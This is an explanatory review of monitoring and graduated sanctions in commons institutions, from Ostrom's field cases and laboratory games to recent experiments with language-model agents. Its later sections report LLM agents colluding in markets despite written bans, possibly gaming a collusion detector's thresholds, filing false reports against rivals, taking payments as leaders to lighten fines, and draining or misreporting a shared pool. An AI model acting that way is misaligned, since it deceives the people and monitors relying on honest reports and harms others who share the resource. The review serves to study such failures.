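Ostrom drew her principles from long-lasting institutions. Without comparing these to similar institutions that failed, nobody could tell whether the principles explained success or were simply common. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) drew 77 cases from 91 later studies. They recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully and whether each principle was present. A case supports a principle if the community succeeded with it or failed without it.

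| Principle | Successes among communities that had it | Successes among communities that lacked it | Supporting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 50 of 63 (79%) |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 35 of 38 (92%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 25 of 36 (69%) |

Accountable monitors have the strongest support of any principle in the review. Graduated sanctions have much less support, and seven of the 19 failed communities in the table had them. In Maharashtra, India, for example, three forest communities had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

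Selective reporting could explain the apparent support for graduated sanctions. More than half of the 77 cases include too little information about graduated sanctions or the outcome to count in the last row, and researchers may be more likely to mention graduated sanctions when they fit the principle. Suppose the sanctions made no difference, so that half of successful communities and half of failed ones had them. If researchers always reported the combinations that fit the principle, but reported those that contradict it only half the time, 67% of published cases would support it, close to the 69% that Cox and colleagues found. Selective reporting could produce the 92% for accountable monitors only if researchers left out more than nine in ten of the contrary cases, which is hard to believe.

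One result in the review is evidence against this kind of bias. Studies that never mentioned the principles supported them about as well as studies that set out to evaluate them, with average scores of 3.97 and 3.60 out of 5. But Cox and colleagues followed each author's judgement when it differed from theirs, so any bias in the original studies would also affect the totals.

The condition of a resource can also affect whether people monitor it. Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with a guard were in worse condition. They inferred that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in poor condition. In other places, a community whose members get on well may find it easier to pay a guard, which would make monitoring look more effective than it is.

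A comparison of two forests in Nepal suggests why accountability matters. In one, the local users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no say over them, and people were cutting too much wood by the end of the study. Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat before the reform, the guards in the second forest had little reason to please the people who depended on their reports.

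### Forest patrols in Ethiopia

Case studies seldom measure how inclined members are to cooperate. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) measured this in 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. Forest users played a public good game for money, stating how much they would contribute for each amount their partner might contribute. Conditional cooperators were those who offered more when their partner gave more. The researchers also surveyed members about how much time they spent patrolling the forest, and compared the condition of the groups' trees.

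Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and these members used patrols to enforce cooperation. Ostrom and Levi described this behaviour when they argued that people keep the rules as long as others do. It also helps explain who takes on the work of monitoring when, in theory, each member would rather leave it to someone else. However, members were not randomly assigned to the 49 groups, so people may also have learned from a thriving forest that cooperation is worthwhile.

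Rustagi later tested this more closely in *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*. Cattle eat the young shoots of broadleaf trees but avoid conifers. If enforcement protects a forest, it should help only the broadleaf trees, whereas better soil or weather would help both. The effects appeared only among young broadleaf trees and were largest for the species that cattle damage most. Rustagi concludes that protecting a forest takes both formal rules and members civic-minded enough to enforce them.

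### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, tested sanctions directly with groups of eight students. In each round, a player divided tokens between a safe investment that paid 5 cents each and a shared pool. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, give the formula for the pool. If the group puts in X tokens, the pool returns 23X − 0.25X² cents, which the players split in proportion to what they put in. After subtracting the 5 cents that each token would have earned elsewhere, the group gains

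18X − 0.25X²

The group's gain is largest, at 324 cents, when the players put in 36 tokens in total. But a selfish player ignores the loss that an extra token causes the others. If the other seven put in Y tokens together, the player's best choice is 36 − Y/2. When all eight reason like this, each puts in 8 tokens. The total is then 64 tokens, and the group's gain falls to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

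The players could not identify one another, and in some groups they could pay a fee to fine another player. The table shows the gains of groups with 25 tokens per player, as a share of the maximum. In one set of sessions, players could talk once and then decide whether to adopt their own fines.

| Condition | Gain from the pool | After subtracting fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
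| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines the group adopted | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion reduced overuse of the pool, but the players spent so much on them that they ended up worse off than with no fines. Talking worked better than fining, even though nobody could enforce the players' agreements. The groups that adopted their own fines after one discussion did best and lost only 3 points to enforcement.

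Falk and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that some players are selfish and others dislike unequal outcomes. A player whose dislike of being behind has strength α will give up a dollar if doing so reduces a richer player's earnings by at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $1.25 when α = 4. When players can neither fine nor talk, the selfish ones determine the result, because the others can retaliate only by overusing the pool as well. Fines let the others discipline them. Talking helps because fair-minded players are willing to hold back if they expect the rest to do so, and discussion leads them to expect it.

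The result for self-chosen fines is the most favourable to Ostrom's view, but also the least secure. Only a few groups took part, and groups that agree to fine themselves may be the ones that would have cooperated anyway. The players were students, playing for small sums, who knew exactly how many tokens each of the others had contributed.

### Punishing on mistaken evidence

In most institutions, members have imperfect information about one another's contributions. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) varied the accuracy of this information in a public good game. Players punished readily even when the information was poor or worthless. Once the errors were more than trivial, punishment could not sustain high contributions, and players earned less than in the same game without punishment.

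Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, varied both the accuracy of monitoring and the strength of punishment. Groups of three played for 50 rounds, and each player chose in every round whether to contribute. In some groups everyone saw the true choices. In others, a player who contributed had a 10% chance of appearing not to have done so. Each unit a punisher spent took three units from the target under standard punishment and six under strong punishment.

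When the information was accurate, players earned more the stronger the punishment was. When it was inaccurate, groups that could not punish earned more than groups with the standard punishment and about the same as groups with the strong punishment, because the gains from the extra cooperation only just covered the fines.

The ten-member linear game shows how this can happen. Full cooperation is worth 1 unit a round to each member, so if 40% of members contribute, the average gain is 0.4. Suppose a light fine takes 0.5 units from a member who seems to have withheld and 0.17 from the punishers, while a heavy fine takes 3 from the member and 0.5 from the punishers. Suppose also that the fines raise contributions as the table shows, and that the light fine raises them less when honest members know they may be fined by mistake.

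| | Members who contribute | Members who seem to withhold | Lost to fines, per member | Net gain, per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fines | 40% | – | 0 | 0.40 |
| Accurate information, light fine | 70% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Accurate information, heavy fine | 94% | 6% | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 10% error, light fine | 60% | 46% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 10% error, heavy fine | 94% | 15.4% | 0.54 | 0.40 |

When information is accurate, a heavy fine that deters cheating seldom has to be imposed. When information contains errors, the group keeps fining even if everyone contributes, because a tenth of the contributors look like cheats in every round. Under the heavy fine, 61% of the fines fall on members who contributed. The light fine does worst because it deters too few cheats to make up for the losses from fining. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel had a similar problem, since they had to punish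 low prices that no firm had caused.

Much of the loss in these experiments arises because nobody receives the fines. If the group shared them out, the heavy fine would waste only the 0.08 units per member spent on punishing, and the net gain would be 0.86. Honest members would still pay an average of 0.30 a round in undeserved fines, but each would receive 0.46 from an equal share of all the fines. Errors should therefore do less harm in an institution that collects fines for its pool than they did in the laboratory groups, as long as members fined by mistake do not stop contributing out of anger.

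### Graduated against strict sanctions

*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) compared a rising scale of sanctions with a flat one, which none of the experiments above did. Participants in a common-pool resource game sanctioned one another either strictly or on a scale that depended on how often the offender had broken the rules. In some groups the experimenters decided which system applied, and in others the participants chose.

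Graduated sanctions did better than strict ones in the long term. This advantage would be expected to take time to appear, because the heavier steps apply only to repeat offenders and a short game therefore consists mostly of light penalties. There was only partial evidence that groups did better under a system they had chosen. The experiment tested penalties that rise with the offender's record, as in Mula and the Japanese villages, so it does not directly support fines like Castellón's, which rose with the seriousness of the offence.

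The largest replication in this field tested whether people prefer groups that can sanction at all. In the original experiment, by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in 2006, 84 people could move between a group that could punish and reward its members and a group that could not, and the group with sanctions grew and prospered. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it exactly with 1,008 people in seven laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). Results from five laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication, and results from the other two were weaker but pointed the same way. There is therefore much more laboratory evidence for having sanctions than for making them graduated.

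### Where field and laboratory disagree

Fines of a few pennies went with very little recorded theft in Castellón, whereas light punishment in the laboratory often left groups poorer than no punishment. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Spanish and Japanese rules made a breach easy to see. A flooded field on a day when its owner had no right to water, or a person on a closed mountain, is hard to mistake. Where doubt remained, a court could look into it. In Mula, judges convicted in only 62% of 282 trials, and sometimes found that the water had leaked through a rabbit hole. Players in Ambrus and Greiner's game had no way to ask whether a bad signal was a mistake. A pool that depends on contributions from private stocks, such as the energy grid, is in this respect more like the laboratory games than Valencia's irrigation.

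Duration accounts for part of the difference. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, had groups play a public good game for either 10 or 50 rounds. Punishment lowered average earnings over 10 rounds but raised them over 50, because after the early rounds the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep people contributing. Ambrus and Greiner's groups also played for 50 rounds, and standard punishment still lowered their earnings when the signals contained errors. A longer game gives people time to learn that cheating is punished, but errors in the signals can still make honest members look like cheats.

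The laboratory and the field also differ in who decides on a penalty. Van Miltenburg (2015), in *Cooperation under Peer Sanctioning Institutions*, studied groups whose members could punish someone only if enough of them agreed. Contributions were highest when a single player could punish, lower when a majority had to agree, and lowest when everyone had to, and groups often failed to reach agreement. Yet the Valencia tribunal is a collective body and has lasted for centuries. Unlike those groups, it has standing judges and fixed rules, so nobody has to win over the offender's neighbours for each case. Collective decisions also prevent one person from punishing members who contribute a lot, which matters more when the stakes are high.

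Most experimenters impose rules on participants, whereas villages write their own. The best result in Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiment came from groups that adopted their own fines, which suggests that this difference matters. But nearly all the successful institutions in the field made their own rules, so there is little to compare them with, and van Klingeren and Buskens found only partial support for the idea in the laboratory. The cost of setting up a system also matters. In *State or Nature?* (2014), Kamei, Putterman and Tyran let participants vote on whether to use formal fines or leave punishment to individuals, and on how the fines would work. Formal fines were popular and efficient when they were free to set up, but individual punishment did better when they were not.

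A thief in Castellón risked a fine of only a few pennies, but he would also have to face his neighbours at the canal for the rest of his life, and Ostrom counts the humiliation of being caught as part of the penalty. Donna and Espín-Sánchez argue that formal fines would have been enough in Mula, where only a farmer's first theft drew a light fine, but they agree that informal penalties would make the system stronger. Both kinds of penalty depend on the offender still being there, under the same name, when the next drought comes. Most laboratory players leave after an hour, and an agent in an open network may leave sooner.

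## Language-model agents that police a shared resource

Since 2024, researchers have studied language models in place of villagers and laboratory players. Usually several copies of a model share a simulated fishery or play a public good game for 10 to 50 rounds. In each round, a program sends every agent a text description of the state of the resource and what happened before, and each agent replies with an amount to take or contribute. In some experiments, agents can also talk, propose rules, check what others did, or give up points to take points from another agent.

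This research started with GovSim, a simulated fishery that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, in which agents had to limit their catches or the fish would run out. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most GovSim groups failed to preserve the fish. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that it helped to tell agents what would happen to the lake if everyone fished more than a given amount. GovSim agents could not spend resources to punish one another.

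### Sharing without enforcement

*Draining the Energy Commons* tested newer models in a setting similar to the energy grid. Four agents each had surplus power by day, demand at night and a private battery, and could add to or draw on a shared reserve that partly refilled itself. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply running. The agents could not talk, see what others gave or took, or penalise anyone. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was at or below its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents asked for an average of 1.21 times the rate over the first 12 rounds, and within five to seven rounds the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest.

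Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even agents who cared only about their own supply would have kept the reserve going if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, so selfishness alone does not explain why the models failed to do so. The models acted as if they valued later rounds much less, which would also make such agents hard to deter with suspension or exclusion.

Larger groups make the problem worse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies, some with a selfish attitude and some with a collective one, and turn them into code that could play in groups of up to 256. Their public good game is the linear game with α = 2 and β = 1, so withholding gains a player 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. They then simulated users who copied whichever model and attitude earned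 more. In larger groups, the selfish strategies took over and the groups earned little. The players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, and they could not sanction each other.

### Paying to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the 2006 experiment in which people moved between groups with and without sanctions. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally within the group. In the group with sanctions, agents could then spend up to 20 more tokens on one another. Each token spent either gave another agent 1 token or took 3 away.

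A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens. Without punishment, average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. The last column of the table shows that figure minus actual earnings, an estimate of what each agent lost to punishment per round.

| Players | Contribution, of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Lost to punishment |
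|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
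| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |

The last four rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They cooperated less than the other models. The o1 models mostly avoided the group with sanctions, and more than half of their contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. At high effort, o3-mini usually joined that group, but punished so much that its agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

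The most cooperative models relied on rewards, whereas people mostly punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that these models understand deterrence. Rewards worked in groups where every agent ran on the same cooperative model, but nobody tested whether they would work with a member who took the rewards and contributed nothing.

Other experiments found that models punish poorly. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), when agents in a repeated donation game could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. In another experiment that the paper reviews, agents could punish those who failed to punish cheats. When the prompt made the agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished the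 cheats. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), whether an agent was punished in one round was almost unrelated to whether it punished in the next. At some model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment, though the paper treats this as a secondary result that needs replication.

The fishery simulated by Gupta and colleagues comes closest to having Ostrom's monitors. Each agent has some chance of inspecting a randomly chosen member and some chance of punishing a member whose catch exceeds the group's agreed limit. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, but inspecting does not. These settings apply only to simple rule-following agents. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation among those agents collapsed sooner.

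Language-model agents in the same fishery had no such numbers. They read a short summary of what a few other members had done and decided whom, if anyone, to punish. Gupta and colleagues did not test these agents without punishment, so the experiment does not show whether punishment helped them. The researchers did test removing the group's vote on a shared rule and the agents' chance to learn from members who earned more. Groups with neither lasted an average of 16 rounds out of a possible 50, compared with 27 for groups with only the vote and 18 for groups with only learning. The results are therefore better evidence that agreeing on a rule helps than that enforcing it does.

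### A published schedule of sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, gave agents a graduated scale of sanctions and published it in advance. Their setting is a market and not a common pool. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products, and both earn more if each firm takes one product for itself. This is illegal collusion in most countries. A program watches the public sales figures for signs of it and applies these steps:

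1. A public warning, with no financial penalty.
2. A fine of 35% of the firm's profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated offences, and never less than $200.
3. Suspension from the market for a fixed number of rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire, and a firm that competes fairly for two rounds earns a credit that reduces its next fine.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without any rules and in 5.6% of the 90 runs with the schedule. It still occurred in 44% of a third set of runs, where the only rule was a written prohibition in the agents' instructions. For GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was worse with the prohibition than without it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that models under pressure to make profits do not treat a written ban as binding.

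The institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, an average of almost five fines per run. A fine of 35% should make dividing the market unprofitable unless doing so raises profits by more than 54%. Firms in the runs without rules earned only about 19% more than firms under the schedule, and the fines account for part of that difference. Agents that weighed the fine exactly would have stopped dividing the market sooner.

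None of the three conditions used a flat fine, so the experiment does not show that starting small was better than one. The detector also used some of the same measures of market concentration that the researchers used to score collusion, so two firms that learned to stay below its thresholds would have looked competitive to both the detector and the researchers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. The incentives in this market also differ from those in a shared pool, because both firms would be better off without the institution, whereas members of a pool gain when others comply.

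### Members who file false reports

The market institution needed no monitor, because the program read the sales figures itself. Where members report one another, some may use reports to harm others. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulations, including a fishery. Half of the agents were well behaved. The other half either ran on models that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code or were told to win by any means. Under the simplest rule, the institution removed any agent that another agent reported.

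The models trained on bad advice had never seen the reporting system, but they filed many false reports against rivals in the two simulations where agents competed for customers or attention. In those simulations, the institution removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, these models' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain that an agent competing for customers gains by removing any rival, while an agent in a fishery gains most by removing those that overfish. The agents with aggressive instructions filed false reports in the fishery too.

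The best remedy applied graduated sanctions to the monitors by keeping a reliability score for each agent, which fell when the agent filed a false report and fell faster with each repeat. For the same share of bad agents removed, it removed half as many good ones as the simplest rule, although no single version worked best everywhere. Such a score requires a way to identify false reports. Ye and Steinhardt used a small language model to identify rule-breakers, and its judgement of an agent matched that of a more expensive model 81 to 89% of the time.

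### Leaders who take payments

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) studied a corrupt enforcer in 4,320 public good games. Five agents played for 15 rounds, each receiving 10 points a round. One agent was the leader throughout, saw exactly what everyone contributed, and could fine the others without giving up any points. In some games, members could offer the leader points, and the leader could keep them and still impose a fine.

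Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna fined members who contributed little or nothing much less if they had offered a payment:

| The leader's instructions | Average fine if the free-rider offered nothing | Average fine if it offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Maximise your own and the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

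In games where each contributed point returned half a point to every player, a member that withheld all 10 of its points gained 5. Under the first leader, a member that withheld and offered nothing would end up 2.7 points worse off on average than if it had contributed. If it offered one point for the lighter fine, and that was enough, it would end up 2.2 points better off. Baltaji and Varshney also ran games in which a scripted free-rider made that offer in every round, and group earnings fell by 15 to 19% in the GPT games.

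Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines made matters worse. Under GPT leaders told to maximise their own earnings, members offered four times as much with disclosure as without it. With the scripted free-rider present, these groups earned 72 points a round without disclosure and 61 with it. The average would have been 110 if the other four had contributed everything, and 50 with no contributions or fines. Disclosure probably did harm because members could see from the published record that payments worked but, unlike Valencia's farmers, could not replace their leader.

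Claude Haiku 5.5 had a different weakness, in that its leaders punished too much. Members rarely offered payments, and leaders were not lenient to those who did. Even when payments were impossible, groups earned 83 points a round under leaders told to maximise their own earnings and only 66 under leaders told to put the group first.

A leader can also harm the pool by taking from it. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents share a fund that doubled after each round, up to a limit. In some games one of them was a "boss", who chose last after seeing what the others took. In others it was a "king", who could also take everything that was left. The other three had no sanctions. Borah's table for six models, with five runs of each, shows how many pools lasted all 12 rounds:

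| Game | Pools that lasted, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 27 |
| A boss | 14 |
| A king | 7 |
| A king who also announces the size of the fund, and may lie | 4 |

The power to take without limit did more damage than the power to lie, so an institution that lets its head or monitor draw on the pool needs to limit what they take as well as check what they report.

### Agents that write and vote on the rules

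Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, lets agents make their own institution. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units a round to stay in. After fishing, an agent can propose a law written as a short computer program. Software tests the law on a copy of the fishery, shows voters a preview of its effects, and enacts it if a majority approves. A law can cap catches, impose penalties, move resources between members or remove a member.

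When fish were plentiful, 30 of the 40 groups that could make laws reached the end without anyone starving, compared with 21 of the 40 that could not. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In another version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, while five members needed 35. One group with laws succeeded in that version, and no group without laws did.

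Removing one member would have brought demand down to exactly 28. Agents often proposed removals but voted them down. Across all three versions of the fishery, they made 2,171 proposals. Catch caps passed 35% of the time, while removals whose preview named the member to be removed passed 1.6% of the time. The removal proposals were also badly judged. In the shrinking lake, 91 of the 118 proposals that named members to remove named two or more, and only one of those 91 passed.

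Rehm then took one removal law from the records and asked agents to vote on versions of it. They approved it 8% of the time when it would remove a named member at once, and 55% of the time when it would do so only in a later crisis. Most agents voting on the deferred version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it. This suggests that an institution should settle its rules on exclusion before it has a case to decide.

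Members of this fishery are removed to save food, not to punish rule-breaking, but the agents still responded to the idea of a fair procedure. Approval of removing another member fell by 28 percentage points when voters read a note saying that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, although the law provided for none of these. Telling voters that the removed member would die lowered approval by only 10 points.

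Other changes helped more than voting did. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units raised successes in the shrinking lake from 1 to 11 of 40. The shortfall was at most 7 units a round, or 84 over the game, so the treasury could have covered it if the agents had passed laws to share out the units. Letting the models reason at length also produced 11 successes, although reasoning models did poorly in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Letting one agent enact laws alone produced 6.

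### What the experiments leave out

Small changes in wording can affect agents' behaviour more than the rules being tested. In Rehm's shrinking-lake experiment, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time with no added note, 91% after one sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% after one about self-interest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that their results largely held when they changed the game's numbers or retold it as a story, but they checked this with only two models. Models may also recognise a public good game from their training data and give the textbook answer, so Gupta and colleagues never told their agents how payoffs worked.

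The penalties are numbers in a prompt, and they affect an agent's behaviour only if its instructions or training lead it to respond to them. Agents may also be unable to see past penalties. In the experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and by Ye and Steinhardt, agents saw only their own last five rounds, so a penalty from round 3 was no longer visible by round 9. Most of the games lasted 15 rounds or fewer, which is too short to test a rising scale of penalties. The models tested are also becoming outdated, as developers have replaced GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. Baltaji and Varshney used the newest models but tested only two.

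Few of these experiments contain the difficulties that make enforcement hard in an open institution.

| Experiment | How the enforcer learns what members did | Can the enforcer be dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Every member sees all contributions | No separate enforcer |
| Gupta and colleagues | Members read a summary of a few others' actions | No separate enforcer |
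| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, *Institutional AI* | A program reads public sales figures | No |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Members report one another | Yes, by false reports |
| Baltaji and Varshney | The leader sees all contributions | Yes, by taking payments |
| Rehm | Laws run on the simulation's own records | No |

Two of the six studies allow dishonest enforcers. Only Ye and Steinhardt's study has evidence that is often wrong, because of false reports and an imperfect judge. None of the six requires an agent to give up anything to find out what another did, so none tests how often language-model agents would audit, or whether they would audit less when penalties rise, as Tsebelis predicted. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) likewise reveals every contribution before agents decide whom to punish. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in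 AI for Science Workflows* (2026), two groups draw on one pool, and members can sanction only their own group.

In the public good games, everyone also receives the same known number of tokens. An agent that sees another contribute 5 of its 20 tokens knows that it kept 15, so agents cannot hide stocks as they can on the energy grid. The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* had private batteries whose charge others could not see, but no one in that simulation could audit or penalise them.
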